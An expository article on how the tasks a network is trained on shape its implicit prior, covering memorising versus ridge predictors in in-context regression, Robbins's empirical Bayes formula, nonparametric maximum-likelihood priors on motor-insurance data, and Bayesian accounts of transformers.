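# How training tasks shape a network's prior, and what that implies for goals it was never trained on

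## Tasks, priors and two ways of learning from many tasks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes to reduce error. A network trained on many related problems may learn to solve only those problems, or it may learn the pattern behind them and handle new ones too. These two outcomes can look similar during training but lead to different behaviour on new problems. Empirical Bayes, the branch of statistics that estimates a distribution of unknowns from many related problems, offers a theory of which outcome to expect. The answer matters wherever people rely on a trained system in situations its training did not cover. It also bears on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

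TabPFN, a network that fills in missing entries in tables, is a working example. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, a program generated a random diagram of causes and effects, pushed random numbers through it, recorded some of the results as columns, and hid part of one column for the network to predict. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network could read the complete rows of a new, real table and fill the gaps in a single pass. On classification problems, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rival methods that had been tuned for four hours. The 2026 version is still trained only on synthetic tables. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by its developer, Prior Labs, it handles up to a million rows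 and leads the standard TabArena benchmark in a single pass.

A user's table was not among the 100 million TabPFN was trained on, so the network must have learned something more general than those individual tables. It is less clear what it learned, or when a network would only memorize its training tables.

### Tasks, priors and posteriors

A *task* is one problem from a family whose members differ in their hidden parameters. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook example of an urn that holds balls of several colours. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back, and the learner must predict the next colour. The share of each colour is the hidden parameter, so each urn is a task. The *task distribution*, which statisticians call the mixing distribution, is the distribution from which tasks come. In the urn example,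 it makes some colour mixtures more common than others.

Suppose the learner considers only two urns, one 80% red and one 20% red, and initially gives each a probability of one half. These probabilities are its *prior*, which is what a predictor assigns to tasks before it sees any evidence about the current one. The first ball is red. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that task, then rescales the results to add up to one. Red is four times as likely from the first urn as from the second, so the probabilities become 80% and 20%. These updated probabilities are the *posterior*. To predict the next ball, the learner averages the two urns' red shares, weighted by the posterior, so the probability of red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

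A network does *in-context learning* when it adapts to a task from examples within a single input, with no change to its weights. TabPFN does this with the rows of a table, and a language model does it when a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof connecting training on many tasks to having a prior. It considers a network that receives one small data set after another, each from a task freshly drawn from some prior, and must predict a held-out answer every time. The network's average loss equals the average cross-entropy between the exact Bayesian prediction and the network's own. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, and for a given target it is smallest when they are identical. So every reduction in loss brings the network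 closer, on average, to the Bayesian prediction for that prior, and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum reproduces it. The choice of training tasks therefore supplies the prior, which doesn't have to be written into the network.

When training repeats a finite list of tasks, the proof still applies, with the list itself as the prior. But a network might instead behave as though its prior were the wider source the list came from.

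### In-context linear regression

Most work on this question follows the experiment in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), because it allows an exact calculation of what each prior implies. A task is a vector $w$ of hidden weights, which are separate from the network's own weights. Each example pairs an input vector $x$ with an output $y = w^\top x$, the sum of the entries of $x$ after each is multiplied by its hidden weight. In the 2022 experiment, $x$ and $w$ each had 20 entries, all drawn from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and each prompt used a new $w$.

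Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the supply of tasks. They drew $M$ weight vectors from the Gaussian once, at the start, and kept them. To build a training sequence they picked one of the $M$ vectors at random, drew new inputs, and computed

$$y_j = w^\top x_j + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The network, a transformer (the design behind today's language models), read the pairs in order and predicted each $y$ from the pairs before it and the current $x$. Training reduced the mean squared error of those predictions. In the main runs $w$ had 8 entries, a sequence held up to 16 examples, and $\sigma^2$ was 0.25. The network therefore almost never met the same sequence twice, but it met the same $M$ tasks over and over.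 Afterwards the experimenters measured its error twice, on fresh sequences from the $M$ training tasks and on sequences from newly drawn vectors.

### Two optimal predictors

The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of $y$ given the context. The noise averages to zero, so that mean is $\hat w^\top x$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean of the hidden weights. The only remaining choice is the prior on $w$, and there are two natural candidates in this experiment.

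One candidate gives each of the $M$ training vectors probability $1/M$ and everything else zero. The posterior mean is then an average of the training vectors in proportion to how well each explains the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)\top} x_j)^2\big)} .$$

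This is the *memorising predictor*, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). No predictor does better if only the training tasks can occur.

The other candidate is the Gaussian that produced the training vectors. With the inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$, the posterior mean becomes

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

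where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, an ordinary line fit (least squares) with an added pull towards zero, and here it serves as the *generalising predictor*. It is optimal if any task from the Gaussian can occur. The pull is strong when the data are few or noisy and fades as examples accumulate. A Gaussian with another centre or spread changes only the point towards which the estimate leans and how hard it leans, as the more general formula in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes explicit. The same work notes that both predictors use the examples only through two totals, $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. They start from identical information, and all the disagreement between them comes from the prior.

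### A worked example

Let $w$ be a single number. Training contained two tasks, $w = -1$ and $w = +1$, and the noise variance is 0.25. The new task is $w = 0.4$. To keep the arithmetic simple, every example has $x = 1$ and the noise happens to be zero, so every output is 0.4.

After one example, the prediction from task $w = +1$ is off by 0.6 and the prediction from $w = -1$ by 1.4. The squared errors are 0.36 and 1.96. Dividing them by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$, negating and exponentiating gives $e^{-0.72} \approx 0.487$ and $e^{-3.92} \approx 0.020$. Rescaled to sum to one, these give weights of 0.96 and 0.04, so the memorising estimate is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92. With one input, the ridge formula reduces to $\sum xy / (\sum x^2 + 0.25)$, which here is 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32.

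| Examples seen | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Each further example multiplies the odds of $+1$ over $-1$ by about 24.5. After four examples the odds are roughly 360,000 to 1, so the memorising predictor puts almost all its probability on a wrong answer, while ridge approaches 0.4. The evidence fits $+1$ poorly, since four misses of 0.6 in the same direction would be unusual for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule does not correct for this poor fit, because it only compares the candidates with one another, and they do not include the possibility that both are wrong.

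The ranking reverses on a training task. If the true weight is $+1$ and every output is 1, the memorising estimate reaches 0.999 after one example, while the ridge estimate reaches 0.80 after one example and 0.94 after four. Training consists entirely of such cases, so the training loss favours the memorising predictor, and it is puzzling that any network should learn ridge instead.

Recognising a known task is quicker than estimating an unknown one. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, quantify the difference in a version of the urn problem. With $D$ known urns, the probability assigned to the wrong ones shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, and about $\log D$ draws are enough to identify the right one. For a new urn with $K$ colours, the best available rule adds one to the count of each colour and divides by the new total. Its excess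 loss after $t$ draws is about $(K-1)/(2t)$, which falls far more slowly.

Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising", because the predictor stores the tasks but none of the individual training sequences. They call it "specialised" instead. The objection is fair, since a memorising predictor does well on new data from the tasks it was trained on, and so generalises by the usual machine learning standard of low error on held-out data.

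The two predictors' estimates also become more similar as $M$ grows. With a thousand training values of a single weight, at least one value would almost certainly be very close to 0.4, and the memorising estimate would be near that value. In higher dimensions this takes far more tasks, because the space to cover grows exponentially with the number of weights. An experiment can distinguish the predictors only while $M$ is small enough for their estimates to differ.

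### Three kinds of novelty

Saying that a network "generalises" means little unless we specify what was new. The mildest case is new data from a known task, with fresh inputs and fresh noise but one of the $M$ training vectors. Ordinary test sets measure this kind of generalisation, and the memorising predictor is optimal for it.

A new task from the same distribution is a harder test. The experimenter draws another $w$ from the Gaussian. This $w$ will differ from all $M$ training vectors, and ridge is the best possible predictor. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) points out that existing theoretical analyses of in-context learning often assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, so a guarantee about "unseen tasks" may not apply once the distribution changes.

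Some tasks lie further out still, outside the distribution's *support*, the set of tasks to which it gives positive probability (for a continuous distribution, positive density). Bayes' rule updates a task's probability by multiplication, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero however many examples arrive. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from this point. The Gaussian experiment cannot test it with a different $w$, because a Gaussian gives some density to every vector. The test would need a different kind of problem, such as one whose outputs depend on the square of $x$. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a neater method. They drew training vectors only from a cap on the surface of a sphere, all within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, and tested on vectors from the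 rest of the surface. A Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior can at best settle on the vector in the cap nearest to the true one.

Whether a task is in the support depends on the prior. In the worked example, $w = 0.4$ is an ordinary draw from the Gaussian prior but is impossible under the two-point prior. Whether a network can learn such a task from examples depends on which of these priors its behaviour reflects after training, and there are three views on which one it reflects.

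Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a capable network with enough data and training must arrive at the memorising predictor, unless limits on its size or training prevent it. Raventós and colleagues argue that once the number of training tasks passes a threshold, the network learns the distribution those tasks came from, even though the memorising predictor would achieve a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the network's output is a weighted average of the memorising predictor and one based on that distribution, with weights that depend on how well each fits the training data and how complex each is.

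## Estimating the distribution behind many tasks: empirical Bayes

Both predictors in the regression experiment start from a known prior. In empirical Bayes, the statistician doesn't know the prior and has to learn about it from the tasks.

### Robbins's formula

Herbert Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), considered a statistician who repeatedly faces the same kind of estimation problem. Each time, an unknown parameter $\lambda$ comes from a fixed but unknown distribution $G$, and the statistician sees an observation $x$ whose probability depends on $\lambda$ in a known way. If someone later revealed the true parameters of all the past problems, the statistician could act as the memorising predictor, giving each of those parameters equal probability and applying Bayes' rule to the next problem. Robbins noted that, under suitable conditions, the resulting estimates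 approach those of someone who knows $G$, because a long enough list of draws from $G$ approximates $G$.

Usually nobody reveals the past parameters, and the statistician has only the observations. For Poisson counts, Robbins found a way to manage without the parameters. The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a fixed period if they occur independently at an average rate $\lambda$, and it gives a count of $x$ the probability $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x/x!$. Averaging over $G$ gives the share of all tasks that should show the count $x$:

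$$f(x) = \int \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!}\, dG(\lambda).$$

The estimate of $\lambda$ with the smallest expected squared error is again the posterior mean:

$$E[\lambda \mid x] = \frac{1}{f(x)}\int \lambda\,\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!}\, dG(\lambda).$$

The integral now contains $\lambda^{x+1}/x!$, which equals $(x+1)$ times $\lambda^{x+1}/(x+1)!$. The integral is therefore $(x+1)$ times the share of tasks that should show the count $x+1$, and

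$$E[\lambda \mid x] = (x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)} .$$

The unknown $G$ no longer appears explicitly. To estimate $f(x)$, the statistician only has to count how many tasks produced each value of $x$.

*Smoothed NPML Estimation of the Risk Distribution Underlying Bonus-Malus Systems* (Denuit and Lambert, 2001) reprints a table of claim counts for 9,461 Belgian motor-insurance policies in 1958. Each policyholder is a task, and $\lambda$ is that driver's average number of claims per year. The last column shows the results of applying Robbins's formula to the counts.

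| Claims in the year | Policyholders | Forecast for next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

For drivers with no claims, the calculation is 1 × 1,317 / 7,840 = 0.168, and for drivers with one claim it is 2 × 239 / 1,317 = 0.363. Forecasts based only on each driver's own record would have been 0 and 1, and the difference comes entirely from the other drivers' records. The small number of drivers with two claims is evidence that most drivers with one claim are ordinary drivers who had a bad year.

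The formula becomes unreliable at the bottom of the table because it divides one very small count by another. It forecasts six claims for a driver who made five and none for the driver who made seven.

The gain from knowing $G$ can be large. In one of Robbins's examples, the rates follow a gamma distribution, a two-parameter distribution over the positive numbers, with mean 10 and variance 1. Estimating each rate by its own count gives an expected squared error of 10. The Bayes estimate reduces this error by a factor of 11, to about 0.91.

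### Modelling the data or modelling the prior

Efron (2014), in *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation*, named two ways of doing empirical Bayes. In *f-modelling*, the statistician estimates $f$, the distribution of the observations, and calculates the posterior mean directly from it, as Robbins did. In *g-modelling*, the statistician estimates the prior $G$ and then applies Bayes' rule. Efron observes that many classic applications use f-modelling, while g-modelling has dominated the theoretical literature.

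F-modelling also works for Gaussian noise. If $x$ is an unknown mean $\theta$ plus noise with variance 1, then

$$E[\theta \mid x] = x + \frac{f'(x)}{f(x)},$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. This is Tweedie's formula. It moves each observation towards values where observations are more common. Polyanskiy and Wu (2021), in *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems*, give ten numbers that show why this is useful. Five lie between −2.43 and 1.52, and five between 8.3 and 10.61. A rule that pulled all ten towards their overall mean, 4.9, would move most of them towards a region with no observations at all. With a two-humped $f$, the formula pulls each number towards its own group.

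The weakness of f-modelling is that the estimated $f$ may be one that no prior could produce. Walhin and Paris (1999), in *Using Mixed Poisson Processes in Connection with Bonus-Malus Systems*, point out that a correct forecast must rise with the number of past claims, but the forecasts in the table fall from 6.00 to 1.75 to 0. G-modelling avoids this because its forecasts come from applying Bayes' rule to an actual prior.

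But g-modelling requires choosing which priors to consider. Actuaries traditionally choose the gamma family. When Denuit and Lambert fitted a gamma prior to the Belgian table, the predicted counts differed from the real ones by more than chance would explain (p = 0.009). They saw no reason why drivers' claim rates should follow a gamma curve, or any other standard one, so they used a method that allows $G$ to have any shape.

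### Why the best-fitting prior is a set of points

The nonparametric maximum-likelihood estimate, or *NPMLE*, is the prior that makes the observed data most probable, with no restriction on its shape:

$$\hat G = \arg\max_{G}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_G(x_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, with one observation from each, and $f_G$ is the distribution of observations that $G$ implies. Polyanskiy and Wu (2020), in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*, trace the method to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956. One might expect a smooth true prior to lead to a smooth estimate, at least with plenty of data. In fact the estimate is a finite set of points, each with its own probability. Simar proved this for Poisson counts in 1976, and Laird and Lindsay extended the result to many other kinds of data over the next few years.

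The proof is short. Take the best-fitting $\hat G$ and move a small amount of probability, $\varepsilon$, to a single parameter value $\theta$. The average log-likelihood changes by about $\varepsilon\,(D(\theta)-1)$, where

$$D(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{f_{\hat G}(x_i)}$$

and $p_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability of observation $i$ if its parameter is $\theta$. No such move can improve the fit, because $\hat G$ is already the best, so $D(\theta)$ is never above 1. The average of $D$ over $\hat G$ is exactly 1, because averaging each numerator over $\hat G$ gives the denominator. A quantity that never exceeds 1 but averages 1 must equal 1 wherever $\hat G$ puts probability. All of the probability in $\hat G$ therefore sits at the highest points of the curve $D$.

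For $\hat G$ to be smooth over some interval, $D$ would have to be perfectly flat there. With Gaussian noise, $D$ is a weighted sum of $n$ bell curves, which has separate peaks but no flat stretches. With Poisson counts, $D$ is $e^{-\theta}$ times a polynomial, which has no flat stretches either. This argument doesn't depend on the true prior, so $\hat G$ isn't smooth even if the true prior is.

Denuit and Lambert settled on a prior with three claim rates for the Belgian data. About 42% of drivers have a rate of practically zero, 57% have a rate of 0.336 claims a year, and the remaining 1% or so have a rate of 2.545. The next table compares the forecasts from this prior with those from Robbins's formula and the best-fitting gamma prior.

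| Claims in the year | Robbins's formula | Three-point prior | Gamma prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 2.21 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 2.49 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 2.54 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.54 | 1.80 |

The methods give nearly the same forecasts for drivers with no claims or one claim, who make up 97% of the portfolio, but different forecasts for the rare drivers with many claims. As claims increase, the three-point forecast levels off just below 2.545, the highest rate in its support, while the gamma forecast rises by about 0.23 per claim without limit.

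### How many points, and where smoothness comes from

The NPMLE never needs more than $n$ points, and it can use all $n$, one per task, if the observations are far enough apart compared with the noise. Maximum likelihood therefore gives essentially the memorising predictor's prior whenever the data clearly identify every training task.

When the noise makes neighbouring tasks overlap, far fewer points are enough. Polyanskiy and Wu proved that, for a single unknown mean with Gaussian noise, the number of points is typically at most a constant times $\log n$, as long as extreme means are rare. Earlier numerical work had suggested something closer to $\sqrt n$. The $\log n$ bound makes sense because a prior with about $\log n$ well-chosen points can imitate any smooth prior so closely that a sample of size $n$ will almost never reveal the difference.

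Han, Shen and Wu (2026), in *Self-regularization and structural adaptation of NPMLE for Gaussian mixture models*, sharpened this result for means that lie within known limits. The number of points in the estimate then grows no faster than $\log n/\log\log n$, which is the best possible rate. That ratio is about 5.3 for a million tasks and 6.8 for a billion. If the true prior itself has finitely many points, the number in the estimate stays bounded as $n$ grows.

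With $d$ unknown numbers per task instead of one, the bound becomes $(\log n/\log\log n)^d$. The regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues had eight hidden weights, so for a million tasks this expression is about $5.3^8$, which is more than half a million. That number is not a prediction, because the theorem gives only the rate of growth and its setting is simpler than regression. But it suggests that the NPMLE gives a compact summary of a million tasks only when each task has very few hidden parameters.

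The best-fitting prior is always a set of points, but a smooth prior may fit almost as well. Walhin and Paris compared the two on 119,853 motor policies. Their NPMLE put 56% of drivers at 0.055 claims a year, 41% at 0.246 and 2% at 0.956. They also fitted a smooth three-parameter family that includes the gamma as a special case. The log-likelihoods were −54,609.46 for the points and −54,609.59 for the smooth curve, so the points made the data only about 1.14 times as probable as the smooth curve did. Data like these can't rule out a smooth prior, but a smooth prior will never fit them better than the best set of points. Smooth estimates come from assuming a smooth family, adding a penalty for roughness, or averaging over many possible priors.

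That choice can matter a great deal for unusual tasks. Denuit and Lambert studied a second portfolio, of about 112,000 policies, where two points fitted well, at 0.068 and 0.446 claims a year. They set premiums from these two points, and then from a smoothed version that replaces each point with a gamma curve. Suppose a new driver pays 100, makes ten claims in the first year, and never claims again.

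| Years since the start | Premium with two points | Premium with the smoothed prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 478 | 2,128 |
| 10 | 478 | 782 |
| 30 | 475 | 277 |
| 50 | 98 | 184 |

Under the two-point prior, the driver is at first certain to be a "bad risk", then switches rapidly and decades later is certain to be a "good risk". After ten claims in one year, this prior gives a forecast of only 0.446 claims for the next, the highest rate it allows. The smoothed prior gives about two. The two priors fit the portfolio about equally well, yet one premium is more than four times the other. Walhin and Paris had seen the same jumps in their data and advised against using the NPMLE to set premiums, though they recommended it for averages over a whole portfolio.

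The NPMLE also has a purely statistical flaw. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for Poisson rates below a known whole-number limit of at least 3, some other estimator is never worse than the NPMLE-based one and is sometimes better. Estimators that average over many possible priors do not have this flaw, and the paper uses them to explain why transformers trained on synthetic data can solve empirical Bayes problems.

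### Many tasks with few observations each

More tasks and more observations per task provide different information. For example, observing a million drivers for one year provides different information from observing a thousand drivers for a thousand years, though both total a million driver-years.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies this with coins. Each of $n$ coins has its own probability $p$ of landing heads, and someone flips each coin $t$ times. The goal is to recover the distribution of $p$ across the coins. The paper measures error by the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance that probability has to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one.

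The obvious method is to compute each coin's share of heads and use the distribution of these shares as the estimate. Its error can be of order $1/\sqrt t$ however many coins there are, because every share is noisy. With two flips per coin, for example, the only possible shares are 0, ½ and 1.

Suppose many coins are each flipped twice, and HH, HT, TH and TT each occur a quarter of the time. Tian and colleagues point out that almost all the coins must then be nearly fair. The average $p$ must be one half, and any real variation among the coins would produce more matching pairs than mixed ones. So if a particular coin landed heads twice, the best estimate of its $p$ is close to one half, not 1.

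The limit exists because $t$ flips per coin give information only about the first $t$ moments of the distribution. The $k$-th moment is the average of $p^k$, which is the chance that a randomly chosen coin lands heads $k$ times in a row. The probability of every possible result of $t$ flips is a combination of the first $t$ moments, so the data can't distinguish two populations of coins that share them, however many coins are flipped.

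For example, in the *two-type population*, half the coins have $p = 1/4$ and half have $p = 3/4$. In the *three-type population*, one eighth of the coins always land tails, three quarters are fair, and one eighth always land heads.

| | Two-type population | Three-type population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of $p$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of $p^2$ | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Average of $p^3$ | 7/32 | 7/32 |
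| Average of $p^4$ | 41/256 | 44/256 |

If someone flips every coin three times, both populations give 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads with probabilities 7/32, 9/32, 9/32 and 7/32, so even a billion coins would not help to tell them apart. If the observed shares matched these probabilities exactly, both populations would be maximum-likelihood estimates. With a fourth flip per coin, the probability of exactly two heads is 21% in the two-type population and 28% in the three-type one, so a few hundred coins are usually enough to tell which population the coins came from.

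The earth mover's distance between these populations is 1/4. More generally, Tian and colleagues show that for every $t$ there are two distributions that agree on the first $t$ moments and lie at least $1/(2t)$ apart, so no method can guarantee an average error below $1/(4t)$, even with unlimited coins. They also give a method that estimates the first $t$ moments and looks for a distribution that matches them. Its error is of order $1/t$, but their guarantee requires the number of coins to grow exponentially with $t$.

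*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that the maximum-likelihood estimate does at least as well as matching moments, without any tuning. Its error is of order $1/t$ when $t$ is at most of order $\log n$, and of order $1/\sqrt{t\log n}$ for larger $t$, up to a little below $n^{2/9}$. In both ranges, no other method improves on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Matching moments fails once $t$ is well above $\log n$, because the data no longer determine the higher moments accurately enough.

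With few flips per coin, extra coins eventually make no difference. With more flips per coin, they help a little, through the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is only 3.7 for a million coins.

The same limit appears in Robbins's original paper. His method for Poisson counts does not carry over fully to coins, because the posterior mean after $t$ flips depends on the results of $t+1$ flips, which the statistician doesn't have. Robbins suggested setting aside one flip per coin. With many coins, this does about as well as knowing the prior but seeing one flip fewer.

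For example, in both populations, the chance of a third head after two heads is (7/32) / (5/16) = 70%. After three heads, the chance of a fourth is 41/56, or 73%, in the two-type population and 44/56, or 79%, in the three-type one. Data from three flips per coin can therefore determine the forecast after two heads but not the one after three.

### Accurate forecasts from a poorly known prior

It may seem that a badly estimated prior must lead to bad forecasts, but often it doesn't. Statisticians measure the quality of the forecasts by *regret*, the extra error of an estimator over one that knows the true prior. With squared error and $n$ tasks, the regret per task is

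$$\text{Regret} = E\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2\Big] - \text{(Bayes error under the true } G).$$

The *minimax* regret is the smallest regret that any estimator can guarantee for every prior in some class. Polyanskiy and Wu determined its order for Poisson rates with a known upper limit:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\log n}{\log\log n}\right)^2 .$$

This rate is only slightly slower than $1/n$. Both Robbins's formula and the NPMLE achieve it. Robbins's formula does so despite its absurd forecasts for the drivers with the most claims, because such drivers are too rare to add much to the average. When the noise is Gaussian and the means lie within known limits, the regret per task is at least of the same order, and the best upper bound known at the time was of order $(\log n)^5/n$.

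These results require some limit on how extreme the parameters can be. If the prior can be any distribution on the real line, the worst-case regret per task with Gaussian noise of variance 1 stays close to 1. Using each observation as its own estimate already does as well as that, so in the worst case the other tasks don't help.

Polyanskiy and Wu also consider a fixed list of parameters, with no distribution behind it. The benchmark is then the memorising predictor again, an estimator that is given the parameters on the list but not which one produced each observation. The minimax regret against this benchmark is at least as large as that against the true prior.

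Recovering the prior is much harder than forecasting. With Gaussian noise the problem is called *deconvolution*, because the noise blurs the prior and the statistician tries to undo the blur. Suppose the prior has a ripple, a regular rise and fall with frequency $\omega$. Noise of variance 1 multiplies the ripple's height by $e^{-\omega^2/2}$. The random error from $n$ observations is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the ripple is visible only if $e^{-\omega^2/2}$ is larger than that, or $\omega$ is below about $\sqrt{\log n}$. The finest visible detail therefore has a width of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. With a million observations, ripples shorter than about 1.7 standard deviations of the noise are invisible. With a trillion, the limit is still about 1.2.

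The coin results follow the same pattern. The noise in a coin's share of heads is of order $1/\sqrt t$, and dividing this by $\sqrt{\log n}$ gives the error rate that Vinayak and colleagues found for larger $t$.

The two problems get easier at very different rates as the number of tasks grows. Going from ten thousand tasks to a million shrinks the finest detectable ripple only from about 2.1 to 1.7 standard deviations, while even the looser Gaussian bound on regret, $(\log n)^5/n$, falls by a factor of 13.

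Tweedie's formula explains how forecasts can be good even when the estimate of the prior is poor. The best forecast depends on the prior only through $f$ and its slope. If the noise smooths a ripple in the prior out of $f$, that ripple has almost no effect on the best forecast. So the details of the prior that are hardest to learn matter least for this kind of forecast.

This works only if new tasks come with the same amount and kind of evidence as the old ones. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times, and we want the chance that its next ten flips are all heads. In the two-type population, the coin probably has $p = 3/4$, and the chance is about 5%. In the three-type population, there is a 4/7 chance that the coin always lands heads, so the chance of ten more heads is about 57%. The two forecasts for the fourth flip alone were much closer, at 73% and 79%. No amount of data with only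 three flips per coin can determine which ten-flip forecast is right. Choosing between them requires an assumption, such as a preference for fewer types or for less extreme ones. Similar ambiguity arises when several goals would earn the same reward in training.

Machine learning researchers adopted empirical Bayes as *learning to learn*. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) describes a learner that sees many tasks from one environment and uses them to narrow its search for solutions to new ones. Later work on meta-learning, the training of systems to learn new tasks quickly, gave the idea a hierarchical-Bayes form. The weights shared by all tasks serve as the prior, and fitting them to one task corresponds to applying Bayes' rule. Training such a system usually rewards accurate predictions on the training tasks, so, as with the coins, it can leave undetermined any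 features of the prior that don't affect those predictions.

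## First view: the network learns the tasks it was trained on

The first view began as an explanation of how language models learn from a prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assumed that each training document has a hidden *concept*, such as "short biography", which governs how one word tends to follow another. Biographies often move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer the document's concept. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model infers the biography concept in the same way and predicts "Polish". The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

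Xie and colleagues' theory makes the strong assumptions that the language model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appeared in training. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to $e^{n r}$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r$ is negative, this relative weight shrinks exponentially. However, prompts don't look like training documents, since few biographies jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided the evidence in each example outweighs the error from the unnatural joins between examples.

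In tests of the theory on an artificial language with five concepts and 1,000 documents, accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed, as the theory would suggest. But a low training loss did not guarantee good use of prompts. In one comparison, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy on prompts, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 96% despite a slightly higher loss on held-out documents.

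Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this account on large language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian learner's forecasts should not drift, on average, as it adds its own predictions to the data. In three experiments, the language models' forecasts did drift, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. The assumption of an exact fit therefore fails for these models, at least on data of this kind. Experiments in which researchers control the whole training distribution give the first view better support.

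### The optimality argument

Müller and colleagues prove that, on a finite list of tasks, the memorising predictor has a lower training loss than any other predictor. A network that does anything else could still reduce its loss by moving towards the memorising predictor. On this reasoning, success on new tasks, rather than failure, needs explaining, and *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* calls such success "rather paradoxical".

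The proof identifies the best predictor but, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes, does not show that a particular network can represent or learn it. Small transformers evidently can do both. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one transformer on flips of coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins for which every probability of heads was equally likely. They tested both on 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 flips, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two training distributions.

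In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) estimated the prior more directly. They had a trained transformer generate a long run of data without any initial examples, then calculated which task the run implied. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the prior implicit in the network's behaviour. For transformers trained on eight tasks, this prior matched the training tasks in linear regression and in the urn problem.

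The optimality argument is weaker for new tasks. In the earlier worked example, the training tasks were $w = -1$ and $w = +1$, every $x$ was 1, and the new task was $w = 0.4$. With 16 examples, a typical sequence from the new task is about 100,000 times less probable under $w = +1$ than a typical sequence from $w = +1$. Such sequences contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so a network could respond to them quite differently from the memorising predictor with almost no increase in loss. Only experiments can show how it responds.

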